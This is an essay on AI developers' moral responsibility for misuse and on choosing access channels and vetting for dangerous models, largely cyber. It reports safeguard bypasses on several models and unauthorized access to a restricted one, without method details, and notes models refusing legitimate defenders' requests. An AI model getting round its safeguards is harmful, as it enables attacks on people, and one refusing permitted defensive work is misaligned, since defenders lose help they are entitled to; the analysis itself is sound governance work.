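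An average can hide the risk of extreme harm. A 0.001% annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe also averages $10 million a year, but while a large developer might be able to compensate the victims of a $500 million fraud, nobody could compensate the victims of the catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the chance that damage will exceed a given sum, which would let the developer limit the chance of catastrophe as well as the average damage.

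The formula also leaves out benefits, so a developer could reduce the result to zero by supplying nobody. In the example, expected harm is $6.7 million higher with private installation than with hosted access. If a hospital could use the model only on its own network, and its patients gained $8 million a year from it, the developer might reasonably accept the extra risk. The developer would still have to justify imposing that risk on people who are not the hospital's patients.

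Finally, some of the harm might happen anyway. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. Whether a developer is entitled to subtract the harm a deployer would do with a competitor's model as well depends on what the developer is responsible for.

### Whether the supplier shares responsibility

Responsibility here means moral responsibility, which can differ from what a court would enforce. The argument that a developer shares responsibility for a deployer's misuse can be set out in steps:

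1. Someone who contributes to another's wrong, and knew or should have known it, bears some responsibility for that wrong, even without wanting it to happen.
2. A developer contributes to a deployer's misuse by supplying the model.
3. The developer could reasonably have foreseen some of that misuse.
4. It supplied the model voluntarily and could have taken reasonable steps to prevent the misuse it could foresee.
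5. If it did not take them, it bears some responsibility for that misuse.

Philosophers disagree about how widely the first premise applies. Christopher Kutz defends a narrower principle, which *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates with the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any of them individually affected the number of deaths. Kutz holds each of them accountable because they intentionally participated in what the group did. A developer whose customer turns to fraud has not intentionally participated in the fraud. Lawson (2013) extends the principle to people who participate knowingly, which would cover a developer that keeps serving a customer after learning of the fraud.

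Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, go further. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew about the contribution and the wrong. B is the badness of the wrong, C the size of the contribution, and S the degree to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and deserves no blame. A developer that wants no part in fraud has an S of zero but may still deserve some blame, because R × B × C can be positive. C is larger when the contribution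 is essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse. Publishing weights is therefore a larger contribution than hosting in one respect, because the developer cannot take them back.

The second premise holds only if the model helped. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that a failed attempt to assist a crime may be wrong but is not complicity. If the model refuses a fraudster's request, or gives useless advice, the developer has contributed nothing to the fraud.

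Foreseeability is the most contentious part of the argument. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its use in armed conflict, even if they never intended it, because such use is reasonably foreseeable. They judge developers by what they could have foreseen, since people who throw a rock at someone's head cannot excuse themselves by refusing to think about where it will land. But almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in the abstract. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises a related worry about Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed responsibility, which by default holds everyone who causally contributed to an outcome fully responsible. The paper argues that blaming toolmakers for what they could not have foreseen or prevented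 would hold them accountable retroactively.

A reasonable answer is that a developer's duty should depend on what it knows. A developer that knows only that some customers will attempt fraud should take general precautions, such as filters and monitoring. If it receives a credible report about one customer, it should investigate them. Trusilo and Danks likewise allow that a developer can reduce or even remove its responsibility by acting to make foreseeable harm less likely. They suggest testing a model's capabilities from several perspectives, putting a digital watermark in its weights, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts. Losing control of published weights does not excuse a developer, since it foresaw that loss when it published them.

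Even a complicit supplier may have acted rightly. Lepora and Goodin were mainly concerned with aid workers, who sometimes have to help a warlord to feed the hungry. Hugo Slim explains in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise* that, in their view, an accomplice has "a case to answer" but may answer it well. A developer might answer that the model's benefits outweighed a risk it had done its best to reduce.

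One reply to the argument is that the deployer chose freely to misuse the model, and that this choice breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. Gardner considers someone who pays a hitman. The hitman could have changed his mind, but the payment still led to the killing. Because he chose freely, he is the killer and the person who paid him is an accomplice, and each is responsible for their own wrong. A free choice therefore need not cancel an earlier contribution, though it doesn't follow that developers are as guilty as someone who hires a hitman, since that person wants the victim dead.

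A closer comparison is a hammer manufacturer, which we do not usually blame when a customer attacks someone with its hammer. But the manufacturer cannot see how customers use their hammers or take one back during an attack. A developer that hosts its model can often see how customers use it and cut off their access, so it has less of an excuse. If it has given up that power by installing the model privately, more of its responsibility depends on how carefully it chose the customer.

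Weapons sellers often defend a sale by saying that someone else would have supplied the buyer. In 2014, Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, quotes the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, who called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Viktor Bout, who sold arms to both sides in Angola's civil war, defended himself in the same way. Stewart (2012), in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, compares the problem to a firing squad. If eight soldiers shoot a prisoner at once, each can say that the prisoner would have died without his bullet, so by this reasoning nobody is responsible for the death.

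The reply is often factually wrong. Christensen points out that a seller would have to know whether its rivals could deliver the same weapons, in the same quantity, at the same time and for the same price. A cheaper supplier may leave a regime with money for more weapons. AI developers would need to know similar things, because a competitor's model may be less capable, more expensive or better guarded. Sometimes a replacement is easy to find. If AFP's account of FoloToy is right, the toymaker switched to another company's platform soon after OpenAI suspended it.

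Gardner does not think an arms dealer can excuse his sales by saying that his rivals would have made them, even when that is true. The dealer must justify his own sales. He may cite his rivals' sales only if he sells in order to prevent them, and dealers who use this defence clearly do not. A developer might honestly claim that it supplies a risky customer to keep that customer away from a more careless competitor. It would then need better safeguards than the competitor has, and it should be turning away similar customers whom no competitor would serve.

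## Choosing how customers reach the model

A developer that decides to supply a customer still has to choose a channel, which largely determines whether the developer can see and stop misuse. Three of the five channels are forms of hosted access, in which the developer offers its own finished product, such as the Claude app, gives deployers direct access to the model, or lets a cloud company resell it. The other two are private installation and open weights.

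### What the developer can do under each channel

Contracts change the details, but the usual position is as follows.

| Channel | Log | Filter | Update | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Conversations and account details | All inputs and outputs | At once, for everyone | Any user |
| Direct hosted access | Requests and answers, unless the contract forbids storing them | All inputs and outputs | At once, for everyone | Any deployer, but seldom one user of its product |
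| Resale through a cloud company | What the cloud company's terms allow, sometimes nothing | With the cloud company's cooperation | Through the cloud company | By asking the cloud company |
| Private installation | Nothing, unless the customer sends records | Only with filters the customer leaves in place | When the customer installs a new version | When a licence key expires, if there is one |
| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing that others cannot remove | Only by publishing a new version, which nobody has to adopt | Nothing |

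Once a deployer builds a product on the model, the developer sees requests from the deployer's account and often has to guess who is behind them. The requests can still help the developer check what the product does. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of a chatbot that is supposed to answer only mathematics questions. The developer can read the instructions the deployer sends with each question, so it could notice if the deployer let the chatbot discuss anything.

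Anthropic used most of the powers of a host when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later restored it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the withdrawal was a response to export controls that the US government imposed after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms on 1 July, but for customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft it had promised only to do so "as quickly as possible".

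A developer has no such powers over a copy inside a customer's network, but it can issue a licence key that expires, or encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane expects licence keys to be less secure than the equivalent controls on a hosted model, and the developer still cannot watch what the customer does. But an expiring key would have helped with the tax authority imagined earlier, whose installed copy kept working under a director who misused it. If the key had to be renewed every three months, the misuse could have continued for at most three months after the developer found out, unless someone broke the key. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy because they cannot always count on an internet connection.

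### Structured access and staged release

Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model without direct access to it, under controls they cannot easily remove. AI researchers at the time were mostly debating which models and code to publish. He pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without having a copy. Withholding information is a crude way to prevent misuse, because nobody can publish only the part of a model that serves good purposes. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People could not use the chatbot at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

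A developer that gives customers access to a model without handing it over can limit who uses it and for what. Shevlane calls these limits "use controls". They can be part of the software, like refusal training, or part of the procedure for getting access, like vetting and quotas. His "modification and reproduction controls" stop people from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls. They include keeping the weights secret and limiting the number of queries so that nobody can train an imitation on the model's answers. A developer needs both kinds, since anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its use controls.

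OpenAI approved each GPT-3 user, banned some uses, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Developers now ask much less of ordinary customers, as PIRG found when it signed up with five developers. They rely more on filters that check every request, and they reserve vetting for the most dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong filters, and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

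Staged release means giving a capability to a few customers before giving it to many. OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-2 in stages by size, publishing only the smaller versions at first. Shevlane considered this imprecise because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. He also did not count it as structured access, since anyone could modify the published copies.

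In more recent stages, access has depended on who the customer is. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar model. A team at Anthropic reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

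The Chinese company Z.ai used a much shorter stage for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no set date for ending the registration they require for their most capable hacking models.

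Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is probably too short for the public to benefit from what the partners find, because fixes take time to reach users. Attackers can exploit that delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 per release.

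### What publishing weights gives up

Z.ai acknowledged that once it published GLM-5.3's weights, it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this loss of control as permanent. People can keep and share copies that the developer cannot recall, and run them where it cannot monitor them. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year later, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

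Safeguards are also weaker when people run their own copy of a model, because they can leave out the filters and monitoring and can often reverse refusal training easily. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added all three to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a test by someone else would be more convincing, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other recent open models.

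A developer can forbid misuse in the licence, though it may struggle to enforce the ban. Governments in the United States have so far done little to make up for this. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The case for openness

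Open models also have large benefits, some of which no hosted model can match. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers sends no patient data to anyone, and no developer can alter or retire the model it depends on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal. Open models also give customers a cheaper choice. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, found one that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30% of the price.

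Releasing the weights also allows outside scrutiny, since some safety research requires them. But weights show only part of how a developer made a model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Shevlane suggested that developers could let outside researchers run their own tools on a hosted model and receive the results, which would allow some scrutiny without releasing the weights.

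Open models can help defenders too. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, Axios reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a company with skilled security staff can use an open model immediately, while a hospital with old equipment may gain little from it and face more attackers.

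The hardest argument to answer is that the developer itself may behave badly. A company that controls access can favour its allies, cut off a critic or read confidential requests, and its customers may never find out. Even if the developer behaves well, its government can overrule it, as Fable 5's customers discovered. While the model was offline, the law firm Steptoe warned that the problem might outlast the dispute.

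Shevlane replies that publishing weights lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Giving them that say would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. He also doubts that wide availability helps the weak. Making handcuffs easy to buy does not spread the power to arrest people, and an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. This is a good argument against the idea that open weights make AI democratic. It is a weaker answer to a newspaper that wants a model its government cannot switch off, because the newspaper needs the freedom to use a model without permission.

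### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a capability protects people only until someone else publishes a model that has it. For general ability, that takes a few months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

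The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. In mid-2026 AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, used different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the lag has grown again. AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities, such as biology.

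Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were secret. This may be because developers tune their models to questions they can see. The lag also doesn't measure differences in price. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

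A delay of about half a year is worthwhile if somebody uses it to prepare. Early users of Mythos Preview spent the time finding flaws, and by September Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Withholding a model helps less when defences take years to build, or when nobody outside the developer knows what to prepare for.

The lag matters just as much to a developer that wants to publish weights. Publishing a model adds little to what misusers can do if better open models already exist, but publishing the best model in the world would immediately end the head start that the lag gives everyone. Between these extremes, each developer can truthfully say that its release is only slightly ahead of the last one, yet together such releases still raise the level of capability available to anyone.

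### Customers who want nothing stored

Many customers in regulated industries want to use a hosted model without the host keeping what they send. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as keeping neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026). Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review because the law requires it to report apparent images of child sexual abuse. Some features may also still store data, according to OpenAI's technical documentation.

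Filters still work under zero retention because they check each request as it arrives, but the developer can no longer connect one request with another. An attacker can spread a harmful project over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks alarming. Stolen passwords are also harder to spot without a record of the account's normal activity. The developer will less often know when to cut a customer off, though it can still do so as fast as before, so in the formula for residual harm d falls while r stays the same.

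For this reason Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. It expected the policy to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI did not follow, and in August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing. In this system, automated tools look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected misuse and can then act against the account. Customers who want to appeal can choose to share more.

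Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that the company announced later. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account, whether they buy from Anthropic or through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warning to the customer's own staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers were to have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This meant giving up records that Anthropic's risk report had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

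Both designs suit an honest deployer, such as a bank that wants to know at once if someone has stolen a password. They also nearly meet the needs of the hypothetical law firm described earlier. They work less well with a dishonest deployer, because the warning about its misuse goes to the deployer itself. OpenAI's design is better in this case because OpenAI also receives a signal, but its staff must judge that signal without seeing the requests. If the deployer says it was a false alarm, OpenAI must either believe it or risk cutting off an innocent customer.

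### A procedure for choosing

The developer should start from the worst plausible misuse by anyone who could get the model through a given channel, including an intruder. It should estimate how long that misuse would take to cause serious harm, and compare this with the time it needs to respond:

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut off access < time to serious harm

The developer can then choose the most open channel that meets this condition. Open weights never meet it, because the developer cannot cut off access. Releasing them is acceptable only if the worst misuse would be tolerable without any response, or if the model adds little to what is already public. The cassava model easily qualifies for open release.

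Suppose instead that a company wants a model to answer its customers' emails, and the worst plausible misuse is invoice fraud that would take three weeks to do serious damage. A private installation with monthly reports would be too slow, because the developer might need five weeks to respond, but direct hosted access with stored logs might cut that to four days. Resale through a cloud company would also work if that company monitors the traffic and acts on what it finds within the three weeks.

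Some misuse, such as an attack on a power grid that takes only hours, happens too fast for the developer to stop through any channel. As in the earlier vaccine laboratory example, the developer has to prevent it beforehand, with filters or vetting, or by withholding the capability. When the estimates are too uncertain to decide between two channels, it is better to start with the less open one, because the developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back.

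Besides a change in the deployer's owners, leaders or purpose, several events should make the developer go through the procedure again:

- Someone finds a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request.
- An update makes the model much better at something dangerous.
- A customer asks for zero retention, or moves to a cloud company that keeps no records, so that detection takes longer.
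- An open model reaches the same capability, so that restricting access now prevents less misuse but still inconveniences defenders.

A customer that has built its business around one channel will resist moving to another, so the developer should tell the customer about these events before supplying the model.

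## Deciding who gets access

Hosted access lets a developer offer the public a model that refuses dangerous requests and give a less restricted version to customers it has vetted. OpenAI does this for computer security through a programme it launched in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

OpenAI needed to know its customers because a request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. A model that refuses all such requests also obstructs the programmer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal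 rates from the leading models.

### From application to revocation

Vetting starts with confirming the applicant's identity. The company Persona checks individual applicants for OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants show a government ID and go through know-your-customer checks like those banks use, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device. These checks tie an account to a real person, which makes a ban harder to evade, but they cannot show that the person is honest.

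Identity is harder to check for an organisation, because a genuine company can employ people who are not who they say they are. In 2025 an analyst told IT Brew that OpenAI's identity check at the time verified organisations rather than individual users. Under Daybreak, an administrator must apply on the organisation's behalf and then turn on access for particular employees or projects. OpenAI therefore still relies on the administrator to know who those employees are.

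The developer then has to establish the applicant's purpose. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security skills, the defensive work it has planned and the account it will use. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can check whether a company does security work, but it cannot check in advance which systems the company will attack. The applicant's answer is therefore mostly a promise, but a specific promise is useful for later monitoring. If a bank said it would review its own code and then starts probing a stranger's network, the developer can compare that activity with the bank's stated purpose. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

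Next, the developer decides how much access to give the applicant. In February OpenAI had one general level of trusted access and an invitation-only programme for customers who needed more. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the further tiers it added in April. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

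OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, from May, gives an example of where the company drew the line between access tiers. GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw for an ordinary user but writes it for a customer with trusted access. It refuses to try the demonstration on a live system even for that customer, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so.

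In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work, such as finding new vulnerabilities and proving that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models answered advanced security requests, such as ones about bypassing a login.

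| Access | Model | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue access gives customers almost no advantage on these requests, although it helps with everyday work such as investigating a break-in. Admitting someone to Red is a much more serious decision. The test measured only whether a model answered, not how much an attacker would gain from the answers.

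OpenAI has since tightened access to Red, the higher tier. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November it had closed Red to individual applicants, with some exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires separate approval even for organisations that already have Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the model's small initial group of customers to fears that it could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands. A tier that was safe to offer widely with one model may also not be safe with its successor, and Blue no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

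Vetting a person is of little use if someone else can log in as that person. From June, OpenAI required stronger account security from individuals who used its most permissive models. In August, it announced that every individual member would need a hardware security key from 1 September, though it later gave existing members until 1 October. The key is a small physical device that stores a secret needed to log in, so a thief who tricks the user into revealing a password still cannot get in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not satisfy the rule, because OpenAI requires a passkey that nobody can copy off the device.

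In May, OpenAI checked directly that individuals signed in by a method that resists phishing, but organisations could simply attest that their staff did. OpenAI requires more for GPT-6 Cyber. Organisations can use the model only after a check of their security setup, and can connect their own software to it only from approved network addresses. These measures would not stop an employee with legitimate access from misusing that access.

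Approval should not last forever, because the customer may change. OpenAI requires applicants to be willing to answer further questions after they get access. A developer could also make every approval expire on a set date unless the customer renews it. At renewal, the developer should ask whether the people who originally needed the capability still work for the customer.

Finally, the developer needs a way to revoke access. Individuals can lose access to Daybreak if they remove their hardware key or turn off the required account security. After fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also revoked access for some Blue accounts after finding that they were affected by a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told the owners to reapply under the current rules.

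OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for fraudsters to learn what to fake, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting an error. A developer could reduce this problem without publishing its checks by letting applicants appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

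Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It chose a group of organisations to receive access rather than inviting applications from any defender who could pass its checks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. A week later, OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* also called OpenAI's approach more open, though "still carefully gated".

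Choosing a few large partners helps because they have professional security teams, and their fixes to a widely used operating system or browser protect many people who never had access to the model. But each partner also employs many people who might have access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across some 40 companies probably had access and considered a leak almost inevitable.

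Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The article relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. The Next Web reported that the group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence of the group's access but not of everything else it said.

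Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond one vendor's environment. It did not confirm who the users were, when they got in or what they did. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Kachwala, 2026) repeats the reassuring claim that they avoided cybersecurity tasks, but that claim also comes from Bloomberg's report. Lindner said China must already have breached the model too, but he was guessing.

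If the reported dates are right, the group had access for two weeks before Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic may have chosen its partners well, because the reported route led through a company that worked for Anthropic, not through a partner. A developer should therefore vet the contractors who can reach a restricted model at least as carefully as its customers. It also needs to know which contractors have that access, and it can easily lose track when a launch involves many suppliers.

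### Why many reliable customers are not a reliable group

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. This would make a group of about 200. Imagine that each of 200 customers is 99.5% likely to stay sound for a year, meaning that no employee misuses the model and no intruder gets in. The figure is invented, but most developers would be pleased with such a customer. If the customers fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails within the year is

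1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a developer has only 50 customers, each with a 0.5% chance of failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 22%. To bring that chance down to 10% with 200 customers, each customer's yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.05%. Vetting cannot reliably tell these two levels of risk apart, since customers at either level will almost certainly have a clean record.

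Two hundred customers of this quality produce an average of one failure a year, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do. If the likely result is a fraud that the developer can detect and stop, the developer can prepare for it and accept the risk. If one failure could start an epidemic, 63% is far too high, and the developer has to admit fewer customers or withhold the capability.

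A developer can also give the most dangerous capability only to customers who need it. If 20 of the 200 customers need it, the chance that at least one of those 20 fails in a year is a little under 10%. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber works this way. A Red customer that can manage with an older model doesn't get the new one, so the new one can't be misused through that customer.

The risk of admitting one more customer can look smaller than it is. With 200 customers, there is already a 63% chance that at least one will fail, so the 201st raises that chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. But if each failure does separate harm, the 201st customer adds as much expected harm as the first. A sales team that looks only at the chance of at least one failure will find each new customer easier to justify than the last.

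In practice, customers' failures are partly correlated. Many customers use the same login software or hire the same contractors, so one flaw can expose several at once. For a given reliability per customer, this usually lowers the chance that at least one fails but raises the chance that many fail together. If all 200 customers depended on the same flawed product and had no other weakness, there would be a 0.5% chance that all of them fail and a 99.5% chance that none does. If they all failed, the developer would have to cut off 200 customers at once, so it should know which suppliers its customers share.

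### Fake accounts and resale

Anyone a developer rejects or bans can try again under another name. This is easy with ordinary accounts, as PIRG's sign-up tests showed. Vetting makes it harder, because each new account needs either another person who can pass the identity check or a convincing forgery. An organised group may still be able to recruit people with clean records.

The developer can estimate how much a ban achieves from the time it takes to detect a fraudster and the time the fraudster needs to return:

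share of time with access = time to detect ÷ (time to detect + time to return)

If detection takes ten days and a new account takes minutes, the fraudster has access almost all the time. If approval for a new account takes two weeks, the fraudster has access about 42% of the time (10 ÷ 24 days). Faster detection also helps, but only if returning is slow. Detection within two days cuts the share to about 13% when approval takes two weeks, but someone who can return within minutes still has access nearly all the time. Banning accounts therefore works much better for restricted capabilities than for a product that anyone can sign up for. It also works only if the developer bans the person along with the account, which requires keeping some record of identity after the account is closed.

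Vetting can fail even when a customer gives its real name. The customer may pass the checks and then let strangers use its account, perhaps for money, so the developer doesn't know who is sending the requests. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing on requests for others, or building the restricted access into a product for outsiders. It also tells organisations that serve the public to switch Daybreak on only in separate, internal projects.

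These separations protect well against accidents, such as a company connecting its public chatbot to a model that will help people break into computers. They are weaker against a customer that wants to resell access. That customer could forward its buyers' requests from its own approved network address, and they would look to the developer like internal work. The developer's best chance of noticing is to look for requests that concern more systems than one company is likely to be responsible for.

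OpenAI also allows some access through security companies, because they already protect many organisations that could not easily use the models themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which these companies build the models into their own products and services. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders, but OpenAI then depends on each company to know its clients.

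A developer can still vet customers when another company hosts its model. Customers can use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, for example, but they still need OpenAI's approval. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access through such platforms because it could see less about who was using the model and why. Requiring approval lets OpenAI decide who gets access, even where it sees less of what they do afterwards.

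### What exclusion costs

Most of the people a vetting process rejects may be honest. For example, 10,000 people might apply for a restricted model, 100 of whom intend to misuse it. If the developer's checks catch 90% of those 100 but also reject 5% of the honest applicants, the developer admits ten misusers and rejects 90 misusers and 495 honest people. About 85% of the people it rejects are then honest. The checks are still worthwhile if ten misusers do much less harm than 100 would have. But a developer that counts every rejection as a prevented attack will greatly overestimate how well its vetting works.

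Small organisations are likely to bear more than their share of this burden. Eight of the first 17 participants listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were large financial firms, such as Citi and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI acknowledged that not every organisation has a round-the-clock security team, and it offered $10 million in credits, with the first grants going to four security companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* later announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support to protect essential services.

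Subsidies help with price but not eligibility, so an independent researcher still cannot normally apply for Red, however cheap it becomes. When vetted access is not practical, a developer can sometimes give people the results instead. OpenAI has offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, so a volunteer who maintains one of them can learn about its flaws without getting a tool that would find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic shares the tools its partners used to find vulnerabilities, but only with trusted security teams that request them. Anthropic considers the bottleneck to be verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, and small projects may need help with that work more than they need the model.

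Some researchers may be unable to get access because of where they live. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in places where its identity and eligibility requirements do not allow it. There is a practical reason for this, since identity documents are probably harder to check in some countries than in others. But with access, a researcher in an excluded country might have found a flaw that endangers users everywhere. Some excluded defenders will turn to open models, as Hugging Face did when American models refused to help it investigate a breach.

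Vetting also requires applicants to give up some privacy. To get individual access to Daybreak, a security researcher has to show a government ID to a company they may know nothing about. Some researchers work under a pseudonym because they investigate criminals or their own government, and a leaked list of names could endanger them. A developer can reduce the risk by storing only the result of the check and a way to recognise the same person again. Some risk remains because the developer needs that second record to keep banned users from returning.

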